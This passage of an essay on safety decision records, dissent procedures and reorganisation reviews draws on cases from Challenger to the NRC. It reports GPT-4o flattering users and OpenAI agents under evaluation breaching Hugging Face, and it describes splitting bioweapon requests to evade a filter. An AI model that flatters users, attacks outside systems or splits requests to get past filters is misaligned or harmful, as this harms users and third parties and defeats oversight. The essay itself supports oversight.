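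Sutcliffe and Ryan's own 1997 study is discouraging about getting designers to write such records. They spent some twenty minutes teaching the questions, options and criteria notation to about twelve software designers from one company. The group then had fifteen minutes to sketch a safety device for a gas jet that must not cause explosions. The notation took up the largest share of their discussion, 31% of the segments in the transcript, while alternative designs took up 24%. The designers argued over whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion, which left less time for the design itself.

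Eight months later, none of the seven who replied to a follow-up had used the method, and none expected to. Five said they had had no opportunity. Most of their work was changing existing software, where they saw little use for a method of comparing new designs. The designers had received only twenty minutes of teaching, and Sutcliffe and Ryan think the method's novelty probably explains much of the talk about it. They also note that no manager had asked the designers to use it. So the study is weak evidence against the notation itself, but it shows quite well what happens when a company teaches a method and then leaves its use voluntary.

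Reports on the shorter decision record are more favorable, though they come mostly from people who had chosen to use it. When Nygard wrote, his company had been keeping such records for about three months. Between six and ten developers had joined projects that used them, and all said they valued the context. In a field report for Agile Alliance, an IBM team describes why it tried them. Joe Runde spent his first two months there chasing people by chat, email and telephone to learn what the team could build, and his colleague Michael Keeling recalls that people had made many decisions in isolation. These accounts make it plausible that newcomers like decision records, but neither reports a test of whether a record keeps a later team from removing a safeguard it still needs.

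### Who pays for the record

The computer scientist Jonathan Grudin explained that systems of this kind often fail because the people who have to do the extra work are not the people who benefit from it. Suppose the engineer writes 50 records in a year and spends half an hour on each, or 25 hours in total. If a single record later saves another team a week of rediscovering split requests, the company has saved time overall, but the engineer has still lost 25 hours and may have left for a competitor by then.

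This is a strong objection because it holds even if no one is lazy or short-sighted. It applies especially at an AI company before a launch, when writing a record takes time away from testing.

The simplest way to reduce the effort is to write less. *The value of design rationale information* (2013) reports two controlled experiments with 75 master's students, who used design rationale documents to carry out various tasks. The value of an item depended heavily on its type and the reader's task. Keeping only the items that readers had needed at least half of the time cut the documentation to about half its full size. Engineers inheriting a filter may need different information from students doing set exercises, so a safety team should check which entries its own staff consult. It should be slow to drop a rarely used entry if the situation that calls for it would be serious.

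A team can also write fewer records. Nygard reserved his for decisions that affect the structure or important properties of a system. A reasonable rule for safety work is to write one when a competent colleague could undo the decision in good faith and cause harm, with no warning in the code. The 0.3 easily meets this test, but most of an engineer's decisions in a given week are more like the colour of the refusal message, which does not.

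Much of the remaining text may already exist. If the company requires a short note before anyone changes a safety setting, that note can serve as the record once someone adds a line on what would justify revisiting the decision. Language-model tools can sometimes recover reasons from old messages, but they can't recover the engineer's, because she gave them in conversation over lunch.

Recording reasons should also help the person who writes them down. If the engineer had had to state her assumptions, she might have noticed that nobody had asked a biologist, and asked one before the launch. Managers can treat records as part of the job by setting aside time for them and giving credit for them at promotion. They can also refuse to approve a change to a safeguard that has no record. The experience of Sutcliffe and Ryan's designers suggests that most people will stop keeping records unless managers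 do something like this.

### An assumption lost among the documents

A written reason helps only if the people who need it can see it. On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software in the system that measured the rocket's position and movement. The project had reused that software almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

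The program converted certain numbers from one format to another, and a number too large for the new format would cause an error that shut the computer down. Engineers found seven variables that could cause this error. Protecting all of them would have used computing time, and the engineers aimed to keep the computer's workload to 80%. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, reasoning that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the values small enough.

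One of the three values depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. On Ariane 4, it could not reach the limit in the first 40 seconds of flight, after which that part of the program stopped running. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, the value grew too large and the backup computer shut down. The active computer, which ran the same software, failed a twentieth of a second later. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

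Partners at several levels of the project had agreed to leave the three variables unprotected. Yet the board found no reference in the source code to the justification for this decision, and concluded that the volume of documents had left the assumption behind it "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The board also praised the programme's documents for their completeness and traceability. More documents would hardly have helped, but a comment beside the unprotected variable, saying that it was safe only on Ariane 4's flight path, would have given a reviewer something to check against the new rocket.

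But the engineers might not have been able to write that comment. The board also found that nobody had fully worked out what values the variable could take after lift-off at the time of the decision. A required entry for evidence could have exposed the gap, but only if someone had filled it in honestly and someone else had read it critically. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the system's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. A ground test with simulated signals would have revealed the fault whatever the documents contained.

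The program that failed had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off. On earlier Arianes, it kept running for a while after lift-off so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, and the board presumed that the project kept the feature because people thought it unwise to change software that had worked well. This is an example of what Nygard calls blind acceptance, and it led to the rocket's destruction. An AI company that is afraid to change inherited safeguards may be making a similar mistake, since a safeguard can also outlive its purpose and interfere with a new system.

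A safety team could adopt several of the board's recommendations with little change. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* says the project should identify every implicit assumption in the code and its justification documents, and check each one against the limits on the equipment's use. Reviewers from outside the project should judge the substance of an argument, not just confirm that someone had carried out a check. Justification documents should get the same attention as code. For the filter, whoever approves a new threshold would also read and approve the change to Record 14.

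### A new part under an old number

General Motors fitted some small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A jolt or a heavy key ring could turn it out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and could keep the air bags from inflating. In April 2006 Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the switch, approved a version with a new spring and plunger that took more force to turn. He kept the old part number, against company rules, according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014).

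People who were not involved in changing a part learn of the change from a new part number. Because the weak switch and the stronger one shared a number, they appeared in the records as the same component. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes an investigator at GM who noticed that the air-bag failures stopped after model year 2007 and wondered whether the switch had changed. It had, but in 2009, and again later under oath, DeGiorgio denied changing it.

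A chronology released by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) shows that Delphi, the supplier, confirmed the new spring and plunger on 29 October 2013, seven and a half years after the approval. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that GM's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Anton Valukas, drew on 41 million documents and 350 interviews. The inquiry concluded that DeGiorgio had known he was approving a change, though he told investigators he could not remember doing so.

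GM therefore had a signed approval all along, but its investigators did not know there was anything to look for, and the unchanged part number suggested that the part was the same. The practice was not limited to one engineer. Delphi's chief executive told Congress that only 40% of the 120,000 engineering changes carmakers had requested in the previous year came with an updated part number (Amend, 2014, *GM, Delphi Testify on Ignition Switch; Industry Issue May Exist*). Many of those changes may have been too small to need a new number, but a change that makes a dangerous part safer does need one, because every older part then becomes suspect.

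An AI company can repeat this error in an afternoon if an engineer retrains the biology filter without changing its version name. The new filter may score the six split questions at 0.2, so that a threshold of 0.3 no longer stops them, while Record 14 and last year's test results still appear to apply. Every change that can alter a safeguard's behaviour should therefore produce a new version number, and each record and test result should name the version it concerns. Software can do most of this automatically, which removes the temptation to skip it. Automatic numbering also doesn't depend on anyone remembering or admitting a change, whereas no template would have protected GM from an engineer who broke the rule and then denied making the change.

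### OpenAI's two accounts of GPT-2

People may disagree about what the reason for a decision was even when it is on file, easy to find and correctly labelled. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) contains much of what belongs in a decision record. The company was worried that people would use such models to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, and said it was not sure the decision was right. It assumed that some other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped that holding it back would give the field time to discuss the question. It promised to return to the subject in six months.

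OpenAI released a larger version in May. That summer, its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* described a plan to release the full model within a few months, which could change in response to findings from OpenAI's research partners or malicious use of the version already released. OpenAI released the full model later that year.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, gives a different explanation. It says the company used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, all developers can do is practise for that moment by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it took this approach with GPT-2. It now expects gradual progress and prefers to release systems, watch how people use them and improve the safeguards as it goes.

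Miles Brundage, who had helped write the 2019 announcement and had left OpenAI five months earlier, accused the company of rewriting history. He argued that the staged release of GPT-2 was an early example of the gradual approach OpenAI now recommends, with lessons shared at each step. He asked rhetorically how much of it had rested on expecting a sudden jump, and answered "None of it" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He feared that the new account would make concerns look alarmist and that staff would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before they could act. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

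The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. They give misuse as the reason and staged release as the method, and the announcement does not mention a sudden jump to AGI. OpenAI's reading also has some support, because the announcement calls the decision an experiment and says the company expected such concerns to grow, so GPT-2 was partly practice for stronger models. But practice also makes sense under gradual progress, which weakens the link OpenAI drew in 2025. Still, Brundage can speak with more authority about his own motives than about those of everyone who signed the original announcement. It had seven signatories, and some may have had a sudden jump in mind without saying so.

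The blogger thezvi offers another reading of the episode in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that the worries look silly now only because nothing bad happened, which nobody could have known beforehand. On this view, releasing a model in stages lets the developer find out whether something bad will happen while it can still stop the release.

The same post quotes the phrase "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" from OpenAI's 2025 explanation, but the page now has "outsized caution". OpenAI apparently reworded the passage after publishing it. The first version comes closer to calling the caution a mistake, and readers of the current page can't tell that it existed. Under Nygard's rule, OpenAI would have kept both versions and marked the first as superseded.

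The explanation chosen affects how a later employee would use the precedent. If OpenAI held GPT-2 back because of a theory it has since abandoned, the episode is of little use to anyone deciding on the next release. But if OpenAI did so because it could not yet tell how people would misuse the model, the same reason may apply again to a far more capable system.

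## Recording a warning, who answered it and how

A decision record explains a choice to people who may later want to change it. Someone who thinks a choice is dangerous often has no authority over it, so she has to write down her reasons and get them to a person who can act on them. That person has to reply, and a successor has to be able to find both the warning and the reply. Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers at NASA's contractor Morton Thiokol wrote clear warnings about the seals that failed, but most of the other requirements were not met.

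### The Challenger warnings on paper

The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, chaired by William Rogers, printed the engineers' memos in its 1986 report. Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering. Gas had recently got past the first ring in a nozzle joint and eroded the backup. If the same thing happened in a joint between segments, Boisjoly wrote, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a full-time team to fix the joint.

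Thiokol set up a task force in August. On 1 October another engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a memo with "HELP!" and complained that people were delaying the task force "by every possible means".

Boisjoly's memo contains a claim, evidence and a request, but it does not mention cold weather or any condition under which the shuttle should stop flying. The company could therefore grant his request, at least formally, while the launches continued.

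In the teleconference the evening before the launch, Lund recommended against flying with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The NASA managers responsible for the boosters challenged his reasoning. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer, and the most senior manager there told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend launching, although the engineers in the room still objected.

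NASA asked for the new recommendation in writing, and a Thiokol vice-president, Joseph Kilminster, signed a one-page fax. He conceded that cold would harden the rings and make them slower to seal, but gave reasons to think the joints would hold anyway. He didn't mention the 53-degree limit or the engineers who opposed the launch.

The managers on the call heard the objection that evening and overruled it. But the commission found that the NASA officials who made the final launch decision never learned of Thiokol's first recommendation or of the engineers' continued opposition. They would not have learned of either from Kilminster's fax.

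Thiokol and NASA also missed a comparison they already had the data to make. During the call, people compared the temperatures of only the flights on which rings had suffered heat damage, and saw no clear pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights. Rings had been damaged on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer, and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. If Boisjoly had been required in 1985 to write down what evidence would change his mind, he or a colleague might have made that comparison months before the launch.

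### How the US nuclear regulator answers a dissenter

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, has an unusually detailed procedure for making managers answer an objection. An employee or contractor can file a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already adopted; a separate procedure, non-concurrence, covers drafts. The steps below come from the NRC's July 2023 directive. Some details may have changed, since the agency revised the programme in March 2026 to cut the time each case takes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026).

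| Step | Who acts | Target, in working days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The programme's manager | 10 |
| Attempt at a quick settlement | The programme's manager, the dissenter and the official who will decide | 10 |
| Choosing a panel | The same people, with the head of the enforcement office | 10 |
| Panel's report | Normally three staff experts | 75 |
| Decision | Head of the office or region that took the disputed position | 30 |
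| Filing an appeal | The dissenter | 15 |
| Decision on the appeal | The agency's top staff official, or the commissioners | 77 |

The NRC expects people to talk to their managers first, and nobody has to keep notes of those talks. The dissenter then fills in a form, where she has to summarise the position she disputes, cite the document that contains it, and explain her own view, what could happen if the agency rejects it, and what she would do instead. She rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. She also names the people she has already spoken to, and can suggest experts for the panel. All of this counts as part of her job, so she can do it in working hours.

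The panel normally includes someone from the dissenter's list. Its chair usually comes from another office and can't be her supervisor or her supervisor's boss. The members first write a short summary of the issues and send it to her for agreement. This prevents the common failure of carefully answering a question she didn't ask. The panel should not consider her motives or qualifications.

The panel only advises. The head of the office makes the decision and sends her a memo with the reasons and any follow-up work. A separate memo assigns that work to someone and sets a completion date. If she appeals, the office head has to write a statement on the disputed points for the more senior official who decides the appeal. There is no further appeal.

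When the case closes, the programme's manager puts the filing, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal in one file, which the agency keeps for 30 years. Staff can see the outcome of each case on an internal website. The dissenter can ask for the file to be made public, but managers decide whether to release it. In a 2014 post, the NRC said it was the only agency, among those it had compared, to publish summaries of these decisions.

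The targets add up to 135 working days for a decision and 227 with an appeal, or about ten and a half months. Real cases have taken that long. In one case, described in documents released by the NRC (2010), an employee objected in October 2008 to the agency's plan for closing a long-running safety issue. The agency appointed a panel that November, and the case was on appeal the following July. AI companies release new models every few months, so a company that copied this timetable would often answer a warning after the model it concerned was already in use.

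The procedure also gives the first decision to the head of the office whose position is in dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, has described cases with opposite results. In *Obstruction of Injustice*, a panel agreed with an employee who said that inspectors had cited a Nebraska plant for five violations of requirements that did not exist. In *NRC's Decision Making*, managers chose three of the four members of a panel on backup generators at an Arizona plant, and a majority sided with management. The dissenter still got a useful record, because the panel made 18 observations about how the agency had handled the approval.

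### NASA's rule

NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) describes a simpler procedure. Anyone who judges that a decision is against the agency's interests, and important enough to need a timely review, can ask higher-level managers to decide. The dissenter can take the case up one level at a time, as far as NASA's Administrator. Officials called technical authorities, who cover engineering, safety and health, guide the case through the process. NASA (2013) traces its protection of dissent to the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*.

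If NASA had extended this rule to contractors, Boisjoly could have taken his objection past the managers who rejected it on the night before the *Challenger* launch, though the decision might still have been the same.

NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of training slides, requires a dissent to have a sound rationale, raise an issue that merits a decision by senior managers, and include a specific request that it be recorded. Remarks such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" do not qualify. These requirements spare senior managers from settling every design argument, but they also exclude a tester who suspects a problem but has no rationale yet.

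### Whether people dare to use these procedures

The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains the best figures, from an internal study of reprisal that draws on more than two decades of staff surveys. In 1994 only 25% of respondents thought the climate for filing a differing professional opinion was favourable, and 40% thought it was not. Some called filing "suicidal to your career". The share of staff who felt safe speaking up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, but did not change significantly after 2009.

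In the 2015 survey, about 62% of employees were willing to use one of the two formal procedures and about 15% were not. Of those unwilling, 82% feared the consequences, or about one in eight of all employees. These would be good figures for an AI company, but the employees who fear the consequences could include the only person who knows about a particular flaw.

People who had filed objections at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave conflicting accounts of how they were treated. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey in which three quarters of respondents reported poor performance reviews after objecting, 63% felt excluded from work, and only 32% thought managers had fully considered their views. In the same year, the NRC reported much more favorable responses from people who had filed differing professional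 opinions. All nine who replied said management had heard them, and eight said it had treated them fairly.

Those nine came from a group of 12 who still worked at the agency. The survey missed anyone who had left in anger, so its result is probably too favourable. The other survey also has a weakness, because people who lost an argument may blame that argument for a poor review. The agency's inspector general checked some of these complaints in 2010 and found that several employees' ratings had dropped just after they filed a non-concurrence, but could not establish that the filing was the cause.

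Official complaints are a poor guide to how common reprisal is. The NRC's study could trace only about five reports of reprisal in three years. It suggested that employees who suffer reprisal may not report it because they expect disbelief, inaction or further reprisal.

### Two sets of warning signs at OpenAI

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the launch, automated tests looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' concern, but decided to launch. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

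The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the tests and user trials over the experts (Willison, 2025). OpenAI also called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when the evidence was human judgement and the numbers looked good.

The decision-makers received the testers' warning and overruled it, but the warning was also very vague. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but nobody explicitly raised it during hands-on testing, and the release process had no test for it. If somebody had asked the testers for the five oddest replies they had seen, a colleague might have recognised the problem. A form that required proof would have been worse than no form, because the testers had none. A warning record therefore has to accept entries such as "something is wrong with the tone,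 and I'm 60% sure it matters".

The warning signs before the 2026 attack on Hugging Face reached different people at different times. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that one of OpenAI's internal teams noticed agents misbehaving under evaluation in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff investigated and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The main part of the attack began on 8 July, and OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI later wrote that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have led to a faster response.

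These accounts do not show whether the on-call staff in June knew what the other team had seen in May. If they did not, the company had information that its decision-makers lacked. If they did, they judged a second sighting tolerable, and a better record would not have prevented that. It is also unclear whether anyone had to make a decision in May. A warning record would have named someone responsible for deciding, and "any further sighting" would have been an obvious reason to reopen it. But that helps only if the on-call procedure requires staff to search for open warnings about the system they are handling.

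### A complete warning record

Suppose the invented chatbot company kept its filter's threshold at 0.3 and now plans to put a much stronger model behind it. The engineer who wrote Record 14 still works there and is worried. Her warning, with the answer added, could look like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | Warning 7, Tuesday 3 November 2026. |
| Claim | If we release the new model on 10 November, people will be able to get real help with a biological weapon by splitting a request into harmless-looking questions. |
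| Evidence | I wrote 20 new split requests, and 13 got past the filter. A biologist read the model's answers to five of those and thought that two would save an attacker weeks. The old model got both wrong. Transcripts are in the restricted test store. |
| Confidence | About 90% that the filter misses most requests of this kind. About 50% that the answers would really help, because that rests on one biologist. |
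| What would change my mind | Two more biologists find nothing in the answers that a textbook lacks, or the filter stops 18 of 20 split requests written by somebody else. |
| Who must answer | Head of biology safeguards. If that post is empty, the head of safety. |
| Deadline | Friday 6 November, noon. If nobody has answered by then, the release waits. |
| Answer and reasons | *Head of biology safeguards, 6 November:* Overruled. Of two more biologists, one found nothing new and the other found one answer that would save some time. I accept that risk because the model can't yet plan several days of laboratory work, which an attacker would also need. We will score whole conversations from 1 February. |
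| Author's reply | I still disagree. Neither of my conditions was met. |
| Reopen when | The model becomes able to plan laboratory work, a new model goes behind the filter, monitoring finds a real split request, or whole-conversation scoring is not running on 1 February 2027. |
| Keeper if the author leaves | The other engineer who maintains the filter. |

The head of biology safeguards may well be right. Either way, someone reading the record a year later can see what she knew, which fact her decision depended on, and that the engineer disagreed. Kilminster's fax to NASA gave reasons but did not mention that engineers disagreed.

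Splitting the engineer's confidence into two figures helped the company use its three days well. She was nearly sure about the filter, so the biologists had little reason to test it again and could spend the time on the question she was unsure about.

The NRC's form has no equivalent of the entries on what would change the author's mind and on reopening the issue. Under the 2023 directive, the agency won't reconsider a decided issue unless there is significant new information, so people can still argue about what counts as significant. Agreeing in advance on what would justify reopening an issue settles much of that argument while both people still remember the case.

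The default in the deadline entry is likely to meet the most resistance because it lets one engineer delay a launch. But the delay lasts only until somebody answers her warning, and the answer can be two sentences long. If the default were to release the model, a busy manager could override any warning by not opening it. A company that finds holding the launch too strict could send unanswered warnings to the next manager up, provided that person has time to act before the launch.

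### Names and thresholds

Some people who record a warning will want to stay anonymous. In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, a review of the NRC's procedures, Harrison (2018) reports that NASA and the NRC accepted anonymous objections and that the drug company Pfizer made confidentiality a priority. The NRC's 2023 directive, however, excludes anonymous filings and refers them to other offices. An employee can instead ask a manager or the programme's manager to file for her and relay messages, though the agency warns that it can't always protect her identity.

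This arrangement suits an AI company better than full anonymity. In a team of seven, the evidence will usually identify the author, because only one or two people have run the test. Nobody can ask an anonymous author for the transcripts, but a go-between from outside her reporting line can get them without telling her manager who she is.

Companies also have to decide how serious a concern must be before anyone can file it. Harrison found that the US aviation regulator allowed formal objections only to its management directives, and only over serious operational or legal concerns or substantive flaws in the process. Senior managers at the NRC largely agreed that the agency should keep filing open and spend less effort on minor cases. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) likewise argues that the response should match the issue's safety significance.

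The GPT-4o case favours accepting warnings that lack a sound rationale. The testers were right, though their unease would probably have failed NASA's requirement for one. An AI company could let anyone file a warning in ten minutes and promise a short written answer to each one, but convene a panel only when the author claims that people could be seriously harmed. Some warnings will be trivial, and a manager who has to answer thirty before a launch may start to skim. Somebody should therefore group the duplicates first, but should not be able to delete any warnings.

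### Closing a warning

At a minimum, only the person named in the record should be able to close a warning, and only by writing down an answer with reasons. The warning's author should see the answer before the warning is closed and be able to add a reply, but should not have a veto, because a stubborn author could then keep a settled question open forever. If the company accepts the risk, the warning and its triggers should stay searchable and be marked as overruled, so that nobody thinks the problem was fixed.

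The person who answers a warning often has a stake in the result. The NRC reduces this problem by giving the office head an independent report before the decision. According to Harrison, a decision-maker at the US Food and Drug Administration's drug centre who rejects the recommendation in such a case has to write a memo explaining why. For a serious warning before a launch, an AI company could ask two knowledgeable people from other teams for a one-page opinion within 48 hours. They might miss something that a 75-day panel would find, but a manager who disagreed with them would have to overrule them in writing.

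### When the author leaves

Under the NRC's 2023 directive, only current employees can appeal, so a dissenter who resigns after losing a case can no longer do so. The rule matters more now that many employees are leaving. One of the agency's commissioners told senators in May 2026 that it had lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior executives and specialists, and hired 59 (Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work*, 2026).

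An AI company can avoid this by attaching the right of appeal to the warning instead of to its author's job. The keeper named in Warning 7 could then appeal or reopen it after the engineer leaves. The keeper should understand the evidence well enough to argue from it, and should agree to the role when the author files the warning, because a volunteer may be hard to find in the author's last week at work.

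The NRC's study of reprisal was a warning that the agency acted on after its author had retired. Renee Pedersen had managed the agency's dissent procedures for many years, and she retired in January 2018, the month the study circulated (Lochbaum, 2018, in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*). She found that the agency had no specific policy on reprisal against people who raise concerns about its mission. That June, the agency's top staff official assigned other people to follow up on her written findings. The 2023 directive lists the study among the reasons for its revisions and refers staff to a policy on retaliation for raising safety concerns.

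### Signs that the procedure has stopped working

In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring erosion problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still redesigning the joint. On 23 January 1986, five days before *Challenger*'s launch, an entry in the system marked the problem as closed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, told the Rogers commission that the staff who ran the system had made the entry by mistake. As a result, he said, the seals did not come up as an open problem in the preflight review.

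The same failure would be easy to miss in an AI company's records. One warning might have the answer "Discussed with the team, closing", with no name or reason. Forty warnings might be closed on the same afternoon, the day before a launch or a reorganisation. Someone might promise a fix "next quarter" that nobody has been assigned to make. The person who must answer a warning might be the head of a team that the company has already dissolved.

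Counting warnings will not reveal any of this. Harrison points out that the number of objections can rise or fall for good reasons or bad ones. A company that received 30 warnings last year and three this year may have fixed its problems or frightened its staff.

It is more useful to read a sample of the warnings. Twice a year, someone from outside the safety organisation could pick ten closed warnings at random and try to work out who made each decision, why, and what would reopen it. The reviewer should also ask each warning's author whether the answer dealt with the concern, including authors who have left, since the NRC's most favourable survey missed them. Someone in personnel could compare authors' performance ratings before and after they filed, as the NRC's inspector general did. One lower rating proves nothing, but if ratings usually fall after people file a warning, their colleagues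 will notice and stop filing.

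## Reviewing a reorganisation before it takes effect

A warning record names the person who must respond to it, but a reorganisation can abolish that person's job. An organisational change review is meant to catch such problems beforehand and delay the change until every safety duty has a competent owner. The method comes from chemical plants and nuclear sites, where engineers have to show that a different valve is safe before they fit it. Moving the person who inspects the valve can be just as dangerous, but companies and regulators were slower to apply the method to staff changes.

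### The engineers who left Longford

Until 1991, Esso's engineers worked every day at the company's gas plant at Longford in Victoria, Australia, where they ran projects and monitored the plant's operation. In 1992 Esso moved them to Melbourne, about two hours away by road. It did not assess the risks first, according to the coroner's findings, *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, which draw heavily on an earlier Royal Commission.

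The engineers kept their projects, but monitoring the plant passed almost entirely to operators and supervisors, who were busy with daily production. Esso said the move had made no difference, because engineers in Melbourne could see the plant's data on a computer system and the plant manager was an engineer. But that system recorded only about 30% of the instruments in the oldest unit, Gas Plant 1. Other readings went onto paper charts, which nobody kept.

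On 25 September 1998, the pumps that circulated warm oil through Gas Plant 1 stopped. A heat exchanger that normally ran at about 100°C cooled to about −48°C, and its steel became brittle. When workers got a pump going again about four hours later, hot oil entered the vessel and cracked it. The escaping gas caught fire, killing two men and injuring eight. The judge who later sentenced Esso thought only one man at the site had known the danger, a fitter trained by the navy, who left by bicycle just before the explosion. (A production coordinator also said he had realised that very cold metal could crack.)

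The Royal Commission found that the move had deprived the operators of expert knowledge of how much cold the equipment could stand. It also thought regular monitoring by qualified engineers would very likely have picked up the warning signs, including alarms that went off so often that operators had come to treat them as a nuisance.

The move was probably one of several causes of the disaster. The commission blamed the operators' ignorance directly on poor training. It also found that Esso had budgeted for a hazard study of Gas Plant 1 in four successive years but never carried it out, and thought it inconceivable that the study would have missed the danger. An old manual, no longer in use, included an instruction to shut down part of the plant if the oil stopped flowing, but didn't explain why. Esso also had six years after the move to notice what was missing. Still, a list of the engineers'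 duties in 1992 would have shown that nobody in the new arrangement had both the time and the training to watch for slow trends.

### Texas City and the Nimrod

BP's refinery at Texas City exploded on 23 March 2005, killing 15 people and injuring 180, after a tower overfilled with flammable liquid. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes years of upheaval there. After merging with Amoco, BP disbanded Amoco's central group for preventing major accidents and left most of its work to individual businesses. For about three years, the refinery's own specialists reported to a shared service group instead of the refinery's leader. The refinery had five plant managers between 2001 and 2003.

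BP cut fixed costs by 25% between 1998 and 2000, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. The refinery lost operators, training staff and part of its training budget, as EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* reports.

The refinery already required a safety review of changes to staffing and organisation, but managers generally didn't carry one out. They did review a plan to give control-room operators more duties, but responded poorly to the findings. The CSB concluded that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had reviewed its changes to personnel, policy and organisation.

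The evidence would not support a much stronger claim. Badly maintained instruments were a more immediate cause, and BP's own audits had already shown that budget cuts were harming safety. A review might only have given managers another warning to overrule. BP agreed that the accident could have been prevented but said, before the final report came out, that it did not understand the basis for some of the board's comments.

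The third case is Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the Ministry of Defence had suffered "deep organisational trauma" from cuts and change between 1998 and 2006, as quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* describes how the ministry began organising itself by project instead of by function, merged its parts into larger and larger bodies, and handed more of its work to industry.

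The ministry's main loss was attention to whether its aircraft were safe to fly. In 2004 and 2005 it outsourced the Nimrod's safety case, the set of documents meant to show that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave said in a 2013 speech, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, that this produced a lot of paper and missed obvious risks.

According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the review found that organisational causes "played a major part" in the loss. But the chain of causes is longer than at Longford. Cuts led to reorganisations, which distracted the people responsible for the safety case, who then failed to find a fire hazard in an ageing aircraft. A review of any one reorganisation might well have approved it, because the harm built up over eight years of reorganisations.

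### The British procedure

In *Organisational change and major accident hazards* (2003), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out a method for reviewing reorganisations at sites with major hazards. One of its examples is a 1992 fire at the chemical company Hickson & Welch, which broke out while workers were cleaning a vessel and killed five employees. After a reorganisation, inexperienced team leaders who reported to an overworked area manager had arranged the cleaning.

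The duty is stricter for nuclear sites. Condition 36 of a British nuclear site licence requires the operator to control any change to its organisation or resources that may affect safety. The operator must classify such changes by their importance to safety and justify them in writing. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can order the operator to halt a change and not resume it without ONR's consent. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) describes four categories of change.

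| Category | Example | Before the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large-scale cuts to a function important to nuclear safety | The operator needs ONR's agreement |
| 2 | A significant reduction in a team with a safety role | The operator gives ONR at least 20 working days' notice, and waits if ONR decides to review the change |
| 3 | A transfer of responsibilities between departments | The operator enters the change in a register that ONR can inspect |
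| 4 | Staff move on after finishing a project | The same |

The operator categorises a reorganisation according to how much harm it could do if managers planned or carried it out badly. The operator may not count the precautions it intends to take. Otherwise every reorganisation would look minor, because the people planning it expect it to go well.

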